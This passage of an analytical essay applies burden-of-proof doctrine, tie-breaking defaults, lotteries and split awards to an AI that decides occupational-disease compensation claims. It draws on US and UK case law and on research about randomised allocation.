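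In *An Essay on Uncertainty and Fact-Finding in Civil Litigation*, Stein (1998) argues that because a judge has to decide and any decision might be wrong, the judge must choose who bears the risk of a mistake. Stein regards that as a moral choice. More research on lung disease would not settle whether that risk should fall on sick workers or on the fund.

### Two burdens with one name

Lawyers have used "burden of proof" both for the burden of persuasion and for a separate burden of production. A party with the burden of production must put forward enough evidence to support its case, or it loses before anyone weighs the two sides.

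The worker meets the burden of production when he submits the first physician's report, since a reasonable person could accept it. The other side then responds with the second physician's report. Both sides have now produced evidence, so only the burden of persuasion can settle the claim.

Winter thinks that in ordinary civil cases the burden of persuasion only resolves ties. If the probability that work was the cause is 0.51, the worker wins, and if it is 0.49 he loses, whichever side has the burden. The burden matters far more under a stricter standard. If the standard were 0.75 and the worker had the burden, he would lose if the probability was below 0.75. If the fund had the burden, it would have to show with a probability of 0.75 that work was not the cause, so the worker would win if the probability that it was the cause was above 0.25. The outcome of any claim between 0.25 and 0.75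 would therefore depend on who had the burden.

A study by Simon and Mahan suggested that jurors demand more proof from civil claimants than judges think the law requires. Commenting on the study, Winter blamed part of the problem on confusing language. One court had told juries that they needed an "actual belief" in the claim, which is a stricter test than finding it more likely than not. Winter would have told jurors little more than that the defendant wins if the two sides seem equally persuasive.

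His advice may be useful for instructing an AI. A prompt stating that the worker "must prove his case" could lead a model to refuse a claim that has a 0.6 probability of being true. A prompt that mentions only ties makes that mistake less likely.

### The "true doubt" rule

For decades, US officials decided injured workers' claims in the worker's favour when the evidence on each side was equally strong. Brown (1995), in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries*, traces the practice to a 1932 case about a labourer who died after collapsing at work on a very hot day. The court held that doubt should favour the employee or his family. The Department of Labor later applied this "true doubt" rule to claims by dock workers and coal miners.

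The U.S. Supreme Court ended the true doubt rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), which decided two claims together. One was from Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years. The administrative law judge found the evidence equally balanced on whether he had pneumoconiosis and whether it had totally disabled him, and she used the rule to decide both points in his favor. She did not need it to decide what had caused the disease, because the regulations presumed that mining was the cause of pneumoconiosis in any miner who had worked in the mines for at least ten years.

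The other claim concerned Michael Santoro, who had injured his back and neck while working for Maher Terminals. Within a few months doctors diagnosed nerve cancer, and he died soon afterwards. His widow claimed that the work injury had disabled him and caused his death. The judge found the evidence on each side "equally probative", meaning equally strong, and awarded her benefits under the true doubt rule.

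The employers argued that the rule conflicted with section 7(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise. The claimants were seeking an order to pay them, so if "burden of proof" meant the burden of persuasion, they had to lose when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Department replied that the phrase meant only the burden of production, which both claimants had met.

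The Supreme Court sided with the employers by six votes to three. Justice O'Connor wrote that by 1946 lawyers ordinarily used "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion. She relied on a 1981 decision in which the Court had required the proponent to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, a standard that makes sense only for persuasion. The Court had read section 7(c) the other way in a footnote to a 1983 decision, but she dismissed that footnote as cursory. She added that Congress had passed the Act to make agencies' procedures more uniform, and that under the Department's reading each agency could choose which side lost when the evidence was evenly balanced.

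Justice Souter, dissenting, thought the phrase was still ambiguous in 1946. Congressional committees had explained it as a burden of "coming forward" with evidence and added that opponents of an order carried a burden too. Both sides may have to produce evidence, but they cannot both bear the burden of persuasion at once. He concluded that section 7(c) left agencies free to decide who should lose a tie. He thought the Department had good reason to choose employers, because earlier courts had described them as "those best able to bear" the risk of error.

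Santoro's widow eventually lost. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an administrative law judge found the evidence at best evenly balanced and refused her benefits. The Benefits Review Board, which hears appeals inside the U.S. Department of Labor, upheld the refusal. The Department dates that decision to 11 October 1996. Under the old rule, a finding of balance had won her the benefits. Terry Gunderson's claim also failed at first because the evidence was evenly balanced.

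The ruling only weakly supports the idea that claimants should lose ties, because the majority was interpreting a statute rather than asking which default was better. Brown thinks the majority read the statute correctly but urges Congress to restore the true doubt rule, which it could do by exempting miners' claims from section 7(c).

Nobody knew how much money was at stake. Brown mentions that an appeals court thought the evidence would "very seldom" be equally strong on both sides. He found no proof that reviving the rule would noticeably change what miners received.

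### Veterans and "approximate balance"

The US Department of Veterans Affairs must still give a claimant the benefit of the doubt when there is an "approximate balance of positive and negative evidence" on any issue that matters to the claim. The practice dates to the years after the Civil War, and Congress made it law in 1988. The word "approximate" makes the rule broader than the true doubt rule, because a veteran can win even if the evidence for the claim is slightly weaker than the evidence against it.

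The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) shows how a claimant can lose even under such a rule. Joshua Bufkin served in the Air Force from late 2005 to early 2006 and left with a hardship discharge. He reported that his wife had threatened suicide if he stayed. Seven years later he claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and four physicians gave opinions:

| Physician | Opinion | Detail |
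|---|---|---|
| First | Bufkin had PTSD | Had not seen his military or medical records |
| Second | He did not meet the criteria | Thought the missing records might have affected the first diagnosis |
| Third | He did not meet the criteria | Noted that his symptoms began a year after discharge |
| Fourth | He had PTSD | Added that other doctors might disagree |

Bufkin argued that the evidence was roughly equal, but the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which makes the Department's final decisions, disagreed. It found the second physician's report "especially persuasive" and gave no weight to letters from Bufkin's wife and mother, who had no medical training. Because the Board found the evidence was not in approximate balance, it did not give him the benefit of the doubt.

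His appeal reached the Supreme Court, which considered how closely a court should check such a finding. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, said the Department first decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence and then judges whether the evidence as a whole is in approximate balance. He considered both steps mainly factual, so the specialist court that hears veterans' appeals may overturn the result only for clear error. That court can still correct the Department without deference if the Department misunderstands what "approximate balance" means or gives the benefit of the doubt to the wrong party.

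Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She accepted deference on the first step but argued that the second applies a legal standard, which somebody has to define. She asked whether two doctors on each side are enough for a balance, and whether the answer changes if one of them won a Nobel Prize for discovering the condition and the others have just left medical school. She also asked whether the opinion of a doctor who examined the veteran balances that of one who did not. She warned that courts would go on "rubberstamping" the Department's answers. Thomas thought such findings depend too much on each veteran's file to guide later cases.

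Thomas's reason for deference is less convincing for an AI. A single model may handle thousands of claims. If it consistently gives too little weight to physicians who examined the claimant, it will repeat that mistake in every file where their evidence matters, and Jackson's questions would then need general answers.

*Bufkin* also shows that whoever decides whether the evidence is balanced largely controls who benefits from the default. Ondecko won before the administrative law judge because the judge found the evidence balanced, and Bufkin lost because the Board did not. Suppose the compensation fund treats any probability from 0.45 to 0.55 as an approximate balance and resolves it for the worker. An AI that puts the worker's claim at 0.46 grants it, while one that puts it at 0.44 refuses. If an appeal reviewer may correct only clear errors, either result will probably stand. A fund that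 adopts a generous default should therefore let reviewers decide afresh whether the evidence is balanced, and should track how often the AI finds that it is.

### When neither account is convincing

Two accounts can be evenly matched because both are weak. In *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), the House of Lords considered the case of an old cargo ship that sank off Algeria in August 1978, in light winds and calm seas, after water poured through a hole in its side. The owners had insured it against "perils of the sea". They suggested that a submerged submarine had hit the ship, while the insurers blamed wear and tear. According to Stein, the trial judge thought neither theory likely but found the submarine more probable, and decided for the owners.

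The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Brandon explained that the owners had the burden of proof throughout. The insurers could suggest another cause, but they did not have to suggest one or prove any they did suggest. The trial judge had wrongly felt compelled to choose between two improbable theories. Brandon described a "third alternative" (quoted on swarb.co.uk), which was to find that the cause remained in doubt and that the owners had therefore failed to prove their case.

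If, hypothetically, the probability of a submarine was 0.10 and the probability of wear and tear was 0.05, the owners' theory was twice as likely as the insurers'. A judge who considered only those two theories would mistakenly put the probability of a submarine at 0.67. Other explanations had a combined probability of 0.85, so a submarine was still very unlikely.

An AI could make the same mistake if the fund simply asks it which physician is more convincing. Suppose dust and smoking each have a 0.2 probability of being the cause, and the other 0.6 belongs to causes that neither physician considered, such as an inherited disorder. The two reports are tied, but the probability that work caused the disease is only 0.2, so a rule that resolves ties for workers would not apply. The fund should ask the AI how likely it is that work caused the disease, and let it consider causes that neither report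 mentions.

Stein accepts that the trial judge made an error but criticises the Lords for rejecting the owners' better argument, that some peril of the sea was the most probable cause even if nobody could identify which one. Six possible perils with a probability of 0.1 each would have a combined probability of 0.6, although none was likely alone. The Lords required the owners to be more specific. In Stein's view, the owners therefore lost for lack of evidence that had gone down with the ship, though they were no more to blame for that than the insurers were. His criticism is right if the combined probability was above one half, but that is open to doubt because the sea was calm and the trial judge had found the ship's plating "in a generally wasted condition".

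### Who should have the burden?

The only general reason Winter could find for putting the burden on the person who sues was to discourage baseless claims. He thought these do more harm than baseless defences, because a defence comes after both sides have paid for lawyers. He admitted this was not a strong reason, since the expense of suing deters most such claims anyway, but considered it "better than flipping a coin". The reason might count for more at a fund where filing a claim is free.

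Another common reason is that people who want to change the status quo should have to justify the change. Brown quotes a legal treatise according to which it is natural for them to bear the risk of failing to do so. On this reasoning, the fund keeps the money, as it would if the AI abstained and nobody acted, but the worker gets a decision he can appeal. Stein thinks a preference for stability helps explain why the owners of the *Popi M* lost but does not justify the result. The fund's possession of the money is not evidence about what caused the worker's disease.

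Courts sometimes give the burden to the party with better access to the evidence. Winter's example is a dispute over whether a driver had permission to use a car, where the court may require the owner to prove that the driver did not. An employer who kept the only records of dust levels would be in a similar position. This reason for assigning the burden is strongest when evidence is missing. It helps little if the employer has handed over every record and the physicians still disagree.

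The burden can also protect the weaker party. Linna and Linna mention exceptions for consumers, and Souter quoted a 1972 Senate report that described "a clear need to resolve doubts in favor of the disabled miner" when there was no definite medical answer. Brown adds that miners have a painful disease and find their claims hard to prove. But someone has to pay for this protection, and in the miners' scheme it was the coal company or, if the company's money was unavailable, a trust fund that was already in deficit when Brown wrote.

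The compensation fund should probably assign the burden of proof by comparing the harm each error would do, because the other reasons for placing it on one side are often indirect ways of estimating that harm. A weaker party usually suffers more from a wrong decision, and wrong payments do more damage when there are many baseless claims. If wrongly refusing the worker is clearly worse than wrongly paying him, he should win when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the two errors are about equally bad, the burden can depend on which side has better access to evidence or on the need to discourage baseless claims.

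The fund could instead help workers by copying the presumption used for Ondecko, that work caused the disease if the worker had been exposed for ten years. But if the presumption only requires the other side to produce evidence, the second physician's report would be enough to rebut it, and the fund would still need a rule for ties.

### The same claim under opposite defaults

The table shows what the AI would do with the worker's claim under three rules. Congress did not define "approximate balance" numerically, so the range of 0.45 to 0.55 is only an illustration.

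| Rule | Probability 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker loses ties (*Greenwich Collieries*) | refuse | refuse | refuse | grant |
| Worker wins exact ties ("true doubt") | refuse | refuse | grant | grant |
| Worker wins an approximate balance | refuse | grant | grant | grant |

The first two rules give different results only when the probability is exactly 0.50. An AI that reports probabilities to several decimal places might almost never reach that figure, so the choice between the rules would hardly matter. The choice matters in practice when the AI recognises that it cannot tell 0.48 from 0.52 and treats both as ties.

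The third rule has the same effect as lowering the threshold for an award to 0.45. The formula for error costs gives that threshold when a wrong refusal is about 22 per cent worse than a wrong payment. If the fund thinks a wrong refusal is three times as bad, even this generous rule is too strict, because the threshold should be 0.25. A default for ties is therefore a poor substitute for setting the threshold correctly. It is most useful when the errors are about equally bad, or when the people in charge cannot agree on how bad each error is.

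### The case for giving an AI a default

Linna and Linna examine what an AI would have to do to reason like a judge. They describe the burden of proof as a way of managing uncertainty. In their view, an AI would undermine procedural justice if it reached a verdict on insufficient evidence instead of finding the claim unproven and applying the burden. They do not test a system, but the requirements they list for judicial decisions, including certainty about the law and reasons that others can check, support the use of defaults.

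A default makes decisions more predictable. If the fund publishes its rule, two workers with tied claims will get the same answer, and a lawyer can tell a client what to expect. An AI that had to pick the better report might pick one physician's today and the other's tomorrow because of a trivial difference in wording.

Defaults also make mistakes easier to find. The AI can record its finding about the evidence separately from the rule it used to turn that finding into a decision, so a reviewer can accept one and reject the other. Courts already correct errors in applying such rules. In *Ceres Marine Terminals, Inc. v. Green* (2011), a federal appeals court reversed an award of disability benefits and two hearing aids because the administrative law judge had not followed the burden of proof set out in *Greenwich Collieries*.

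An AI that refuses the claim under the default can also be as honest with the worker as one that abstains, because it can tell him that the evidence was balanced and that the rules required him to prove his claim.

The fund could build this separation into the system. The AI would report only how likely it is that work caused the disease, and ordinary software would apply the default. If the AI is never given the default, it can't make the mistake Winter worried about, which is letting the burden influence how it weighs the evidence.

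Linna and Linna are cautious about whether current models are ready. Burden-of-proof rules are often unwritten and vary between countries and areas of law. Judges may also allow for the difficulty of proving a negative, such as that a worker was never exposed to dust. A single fund can avoid much of this trouble by writing down one rule. Calibration is a bigger obstacle, because an overconfident model will seldom rate the evidence as evenly balanced, so the default will seldom apply, however well the fund has chosen it. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases, which excludes claims with two sound and opposite expert reports.

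### Does a default reward manufactured doubt?

A party that wins ties can win by creating enough doubt, without proving anything. If the first physician's report stood alone, the probability that work caused the disease would be 0.8 and the worker would win. If workers lose ties, the employer can defeat the claim by paying for a second report of equal strength, which brings the probability down to 0.5. The employer does not have to find out what caused the disease, just as the insurers of the *Popi M* did not have to explain why it sank.

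Giving the burden of proof to the employer would not remove the incentive to create doubt. A slightly stronger report, with a likelihood ratio of 1/5 instead of 1/4, would bring the probability down to 0.44, and the employer would win under all three rules in the table. If workers won ties, a worker facing strong evidence against him would also gain from buying just enough evidence to reach a tie.

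A better protection is to give manufactured doubt less weight. If the employer consulted ten physicians and submitted the one helpful opinion, the report may have a ratio of only about 1/1.1, as in the earlier example of a lawyer searching for an expert. The probability would then fall from 0.8 to about 0.78, and the worker would still win. This would require the fund to make both sides disclose every opinion they obtained.

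It is easiest to create doubt when the decision-maker merely counts experts. The U.S. Department of Labor's Benefits Review Board once sent a claim back because the administrative law judge had not explained why he found the medical evidence evenly balanced. He seemed to have relied on an even count of doctors, three who thought the claimant was totally disabled and three who thought he could work. Similarly, the fund could refuse to apply its default until the AI has explained why the reports are equally strong.

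Stein considers a related worry, that claimants who can win on thin evidence will arrange the evidence to suit themselves. He replies that people manipulate evidence under every rule, and that a stricter standard of proof doesn't stop them from lying. Courts can punish a party that hides evidence and assume that the hidden evidence was unfavourable. Those penalties would work against an employer that concealed its dust records, but would do little against one that openly hired a sincere physician with an unusual opinion, because that employer would have hidden nothing.

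### Does a default put every error on the same side?

When an AI decides many claims on uncertain evidence, its errors usually fall on both sides. If it grants 100 claims that each have a 0.65 probability of being valid and refuses 100 that each have a 0.35 probability, it will on average make 35 wrong payments and 35 wrong refusals. A default for ties puts all the errors on one side. The table shows the expected results for 100 claims at exactly 0.5.

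| Default | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Total loss if each error costs 100 | Total loss if a wrong refusal costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker loses | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Worker wins | 0 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The default determines which side bears all the errors, but not how many there are. If workers lose ties, 50 people with sound claims get nothing, and the fund never pays an unsound claim because of a tie.

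Supporters can reply that some parties are better able to absorb errors. The fund handles many claims and can plan for some wrong payments, perhaps by raising the contributions it collects. Each worker has only one claim, and can't make up for a wrong refusal by winning the next case. This is a good argument for resolving ties in favour of workers, as long as the fund can afford it. It doesn't support the more usual rule, under which the worker loses.

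Stein argues that the law should treat wrongly taking money from a claimant as just as bad as wrongly taking it from a defendant. He uses this principle to defend claimants whose cases are more probable than not but rest on thin evidence. When the probability is exactly 0.5, the principle gives neither side a better right to win, but a default still gives one of them everything. Someone who thinks both have an equal claim to the 100 units could object that the fund should give them equal chances of getting the money, or equal shares of it.

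## The view that the outcome should be drawn by lot or divided

People who would draw lots and people who would divide the award both start from the premise that neither side is entitled to all of the money if the evidence gives neither the better claim. The fund could give the worker an even chance of receiving 100 units or pay him 50, and either policy would cost it 50 on average.

Reiff (2009), in *Proportionality, winner take all, and distributive justice*, argues that in almost every kind of dispute, two equally strong claims should receive equal shares unless someone can justify a different division. He would normally meet unequal claims in proportion to their strength, whereas courts usually give everything to the party with the stronger legal claim, even if it is only slightly stronger.

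Reiff doesn't think a dispute about facts automatically gives both sides a claim. Suppose one person says a payment was a loan and the other says it was a gift. If one of them is lying, the liar has no claim, even if it is hard to tell who is lying. Both have a claim only if the circumstances were ambiguous through no fault of theirs and each could reasonably have believed their own version.

The worker and the fund are both honest, but honesty may not give each of them a claim. In the loan example, both people have a claim because Reiff assumes that the aim is to protect reasonable expectations. A compensation fund aims instead to pay for disease that work caused. It owes the worker either 100 units or nothing, and the probability of 0.5 describes only what the AI knows. Supporters of lots and division can reasonably answer that a decision-maker who cannot tell which side is right has no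 good reason to favour one. Still, the premise that both sides have a claim is weaker here than in the standard example of two patients who both certainly need the only available kidney.

### What a coin toss costs

Suppose the AI grants the award with probability q. Using the earlier symbols, its expected loss is

q × (1 − p) × A + (1 − q) × p × B.

A lottery's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses from granting and refusing, so it is never lower than the smaller of the two. When p is 0.5 and each error causes a loss of 100, granting, refusing and any lottery between them all have an expected loss of 50. If a wrong refusal instead causes a loss of 300, granting still has an expected loss of 50, but a fair coin toss has one of 100.

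In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), Goldberg, Fanti and Shah prove a general version of this result for funders choosing among research proposals. If a funder knows the probabilities that link reviews to quality, some non-random choice does at least as well as the best lottery.

They still recommend lotteries for funders who know only a range for each proposal's quality and want to limit the damage in the worst case. Suppose the AI can only narrow the probability that work caused the disease to between 0.2 and 0.8. If either error counts as a loss of 100, granting the claim could have an expected loss as high as 80, and so could refusing it, but tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of 50 anywhere in the range. If the range is 0.45 to 0.55, the worst case for either decision is 55, so the coin reduces it by only 5.

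An AI that had no way to narrow down the probability that work caused the disease would have to weight the lottery by the loss from each kind of error. If a wrong refusal causes a loss of 300 and a wrong grant a loss of 100, it should grant with probability 0.75. Its expected loss is then 75 whether or not work caused the disease, while always granting could lose 100 and always refusing could lose 300. The lottery limits only the expected loss, and somebody may still bear the full loss after the draw. The argument also suits thin or poorly understood evidence better than two thorough reports that balance each other, since balanced reports may leave the AI fairly sure that the probability is close to 0.5.

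### How lots spread the errors

When the evidence is exactly balanced and either error would be equally bad, the case for lots therefore rests on fairness and on how lots spread the errors. Suppose the fund has 1,000 claims, each with a 0.5 probability of being valid. They might all depend on one unresolved scientific question, such as whether a certain dust can cause this disease at low doses, or each might depend on its own facts, such as how much dust the worker inhaled.

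| What the claims turn on | Always refuse | Always grant | Toss a coin for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, and dust was the cause | 1,000 wrong refusals | no errors | about 500 wrong refusals |
| One question, and dust was not the cause | no errors | 1,000 wrong payments | about 500 wrong payments |
| Separate facts | about 500 wrong refusals | about 500 wrong payments | about 250 of each |

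If one question decides every claim, a fixed rule gets all 1,000 right or all 1,000 wrong. Separate coin tosses get about 500 wrong whatever the answer turns out to be. The expected number of errors is 500 either way, but the coin rules out the disaster, along with the perfect result. That is valuable if harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance if the fund could survive 500 wrong payments but not 1,000. (One toss for all the claims together would bring the disaster back.)

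If the fund flipped a coin for each claim, it would be certain to treat about 500 people wrongly, and it would give opposite answers to workers whose claims are alike in every relevant way. If scientists later settled the question, a fund with a fixed rule would have to reverse either every decision or none, which is simpler than working out which workers had won and which had lost.

If the claims depend on separate facts, the coin and the fixed rule each make about 500 errors, usually between 470 and 530. The coin splits its errors about evenly between workers and the fund, which should appeal to anyone who objected that a default puts every error on one side.

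### Broome's argument for lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make the fullest case for building lotteries into automated decisions. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to something when it is owed to them as a matter of fairness. The person still has that claim when somebody else's is slightly stronger. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 0.51 chance of surviving with it and the other 0.49. If the hospital always chooses the patient with the higher figure, the second patient has no chance of getting the kidney because of a difference of 0.02.

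Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims, because the loser would at least have had a chance, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim happened to win. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the strongest claims, excludes the weakest, and draws lots among those near the cut-off.

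Supporters of drawing lots also argue that refusing every tied claim can shut the same people out repeatedly. Suppose the worker applies to three agencies that rely on the same medical file and refuse claims when the evidence is evenly balanced. He gets nothing from any of them, and neither does anyone else in his position. If each agency tossed its own coin instead, on average only one such worker in eight would get nothing.

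Jain and colleagues simulated this effect with several decision-makers choosing among the same applicants. Each had enough places for a quarter of the applicants and a slightly inaccurate estimate of how strong their claims were. In one set of simulations, a partial lottery reduced the expected success rate among the people chosen by 2 per cent. When there were more than two decision-makers, the lottery also made the share of applicants whom everybody rejected fall by more than 20 per cent.

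They also used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate allocating help to unemployed people, aiming to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right only 63.3 per cent of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. Drawing lots for half the places, among people near the cut-off, lowered that figure by just 0.8 per cent. A lottery loses little accuracy when predictions are this weak, because the ranking near the cut-off contains little information.

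Their argument is about scarcity, but the worker may not be competing with anyone. If the fund can pay every sound claim, awarding him 100 units takes nothing from another claimant. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately and try to find out whether the accusation is true. The same is true of a compensation claim. The argument for lots is much stronger if the fund has a fixed budget, so that paying a tied claim leaves less for other claimants.

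Claimants may also dislike drawing lots. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed people on what to do when equally good models give different answers about the same person. Participants strongly disliked choosing at random and were more comfortable with a more complex model. The paper suggests that people may expect machine learning to find the best answer, which makes a lottery seem crude. That expectation is mistaken when there is a real tie, but the fund would have to explain why to every worker who lost.

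### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have used lotteries to make decisions since at least 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted one. In 2021 the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), a public funder, became the first in the world to allow them across all its grant schemes, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*. Under SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, panel members discuss each proposal and vote separately on a scale from 1 to 9. A statistical model then ranks the proposals, adjusting for members who mark harshly or miss a vote. If the money runs out partway through a group of proposals of equal quality, the committee may draw lots within the group or reject the whole group.

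The Swiss method needs a definition of "equal". *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) proposes calculating a range of plausible ranks for each proposal and entering the proposal in the lottery if that range includes the provisional cut-off. The compensation fund could similarly draw lots only when the AI's range of plausible probabilities includes the threshold for an award.

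If the fund tosses a coin for claims between 0.45 and 0.55, a tiny change can have a large effect, because a worker at 0.449 has no chance of an award and a worker at 0.451 has an even chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) identifies this fault in existing funding lotteries and proposes chances that change gradually with the score. The fund could, for example, raise the chance of an award steadily from 0 at 0.45 to 1 at 0.55, so that a claim at 0.47 would have a chance of 0.2.

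The British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, uses a simpler design for its small research grants. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws the winners by lot from the 60 per cent or so that pass. Goldberg and colleagues criticise this kind of scheme because a clearly weaker proposal can win over a clearly stronger one.

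The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives results from the trial's first three years. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent, and the share going to Black or Black British researchers from 2 to 3 per cent. Most of this change seems to come from who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers made 13 per cent of applications before the lottery was introduced and 19 per cent afterwards, so their share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications in both periods. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how good the resulting research will be.

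The Academy's chief executive also reported that rejected applicants were more willing to accept the outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). People who lose a draw can reasonably think their work was good enough. A worker might take less comfort from learning that his claim was as good as one that succeeded, since he needs the money to live on.

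A lottery that covers too many cases discards evidence. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared ways of accepting a few more papers from 10,625 that a computer-science conference had rejected. Papers with the highest average review scores later received more citations than papers drawn at random. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery when the extra places equalled a tenth of the year's acceptances. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the study suggests that even the scores of rejected papers contain useful information.

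Reviewers' scores are also unreliable enough to make some draws reasonable. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. The compensation fund should still keep its lottery narrow, because tossing a coin over a claim that has a 0.7 probability of being valid raises the expected loss from 30 to 50 when either error means a loss of 100.

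### Clinical equipoise

When experts disagree, doctors also use chance for another reason, to test treatments in randomised trials. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, which seems wrong if the doctor already thinks one treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman rejected the older answer that the doctor must be exactly undecided, because a hunch or a few early results would be enough to tip the doctor towards one treatment.

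Freedman proposed a different condition, clinical equipoise, which holds when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients, because respected colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also have a good chance of settling the disagreement. An AI that advises on treatment could apply this condition by telling a patient about a suitable trial when it finds specialists are split, and the patient can still refuse to take part.

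A coin toss over compensation has no such benefit. Workers are paid after they fall ill, so paying half of them at random would reveal nothing about what caused the disease. The fund could learn more by randomising its investigations. It might choose half its tied claims at random for a specialist's reconstruction of the dust levels, then see how often this broke the tie. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) describes a similar use of random allocation, in which planners use the resulting data to design a better rule and continue randomising so that they can keep learning.

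### Coons and the split award

The law professor John Coons argued in 1964 that courts should sometimes impose a compromise. His original proposal was limited to cases where the two sides' positions were perfectly balanced and the judge had no principled basis for choosing between them. The claimant would then receive half of what a win would bring. *Expected Value Arbitration* (Davis, 2004) traces the debate that followed.

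Others later dropped the requirement of perfect balance. In the 1980s Kaye, David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell explored awards in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm, so that a plaintiff claiming 100 units would receive 70 if that probability were 0.7. Abramowicz (2001), in *A Compromise Approach to Compromise Verdicts*, would keep all-or-nothing verdicts for claims that are very likely or very unlikely to be right, and allow compromise when the evidence is closer to even.

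*Of Equal Wrongs and Half Rights* (Parchomovsky, Siegelman and Thel, 2007) proposes splitting awards only in disputes over windfalls, meaning gains and losses that nobody could reasonably have been expected to promote, prevent or allocate in advance. The worker's claim probably isn't such a dispute, because an employer can often reduce dust.

Davis himself proposes that, in arbitration both sides have chosen, the arbitrator should award the average of what different courts might decide, weighted by how likely each result is. In his example, a driver swerves to avoid another car at a junction, hits a telephone pole and is injured. Each driver says the other ran a red light, and there is no other evidence. If the injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000 at trial, she receives $50,000.

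Davis's method can give a very different result from a proportional award. Suppose the worker bears the burden of proof and every assessor would put the probability of his claim at exactly 0.5. He would lose before every assessor, so Davis's method gives him nothing, while a proportional award gives him 50. If half the assessors would put the probability slightly above 0.5 and half slightly below, both methods give him 50. A fund that wants to split ties because neither side has the better claim should therefore base the award on the probability of the claim rather than on a forecast of what other decision-makers would do.

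### Average errors and large errors

A half award is always wrong by 50, because the correct award is either 100 or nothing. If both are equally likely, an all-or-nothing decision has an even chance of being exactly right or wrong by 100, so its average error is also 50. The half award does better if large errors matter more than small ones. Squaring each error before averaging is the usual way to give large errors more weight. The half award then has an average squared error of 50² = 2,500, compared with (0 + 100²) / 2 = 5,000 for the all-or-nothing decision.

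The general formula for the expected squared error of an award of x units is

p × (100 − x)² + (1 − p) × x²,

and it is smallest when x = 100p. Proportional awards therefore always minimise the squared error, but they do not minimise the average error, as the table shows.

| Probability | Average error, all or nothing | Average error, proportional | Squared error, all or nothing | Squared error, proportional |
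|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 48 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 32 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 500 | 475 |

When the evidence is tied, dividing the award halves the squared error without raising the average error. When one side has a 0.95 probability of being right, dividing the award in proportion to the probabilities nearly doubles the average error and only slightly reduces the squared error. These figures support Abramowicz's view that compromise is most defensible when the evidence is close to even.

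Squaring the errors makes an error of 100 count four times as much as an error of 50. That may be roughly right for a worker who would spend the first 50 units on food and rent and the rest on things he needs less. It is wrong if he needs 80 units for a treatment and can do little with 50. For the fund, which pays thousands of claims, the size of any one error hardly matters. Comparing squared errors therefore gives the fund a good reason to split only if it knows something about how claimants use the money.

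### Shares or chances?

Dividing the award and drawing lots give the worker the same amount on average, so the choice between them depends on risk and on what he can do with half. Reiff observes that people generally prefer equal shares to equal chances when both are possible. Most would rather have a guaranteed 50 units than a coin toss for 100, especially when they are poor or ill. Money can be divided, whereas Broome intended lotteries for indivisible things such as a kidney.

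Splitting the compensation guarantees that every decision is wrong. If 1,000 workers have tied claims that depend on separate facts, about 500 receive half of what the fund owes them and the rest receive 50 units it does not owe. Tossing a coin for each claim would make about half the awards exactly right. Someone who thinks that a worker with a sound claim has a right to full compensation may therefore prefer a coin toss, because it at least sometimes respects that right.

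Disputes over value are much better suited to compromise than the worker's claim, which has no middle answer. *Valuation Averaging* (2003) points out that a court can split the difference between two valuations instead of choosing one. In *Stephens v Cannon*, the experts valued the same unbuilt house at £1.5 million and £1.9 million. The midpoint of £1.7 million could easily have been closest to the truth, and if the true value lay between the two figures, it would have been wrong by at most £200,000.

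Many other decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient or whether a court should deport someone, cannot be divided. Compensation may also depend on a status, such as being officially disabled, that gives access to medical care or a pension. The fund could still draw lots in such cases, or grant the status for a limited time and then review it.

### Giving reasons for a random decision

A worker who loses by a coin toss gets no reason connected with his own claim. Brewer's supporters would say that this denies him the reasoned decision he is entitled to. Defenders of the coin toss can reply that the evidence in his case gives no further reason to decide either way. A fixed default doesn't supply one either, although it may rest on general reasons about costs or access to evidence.

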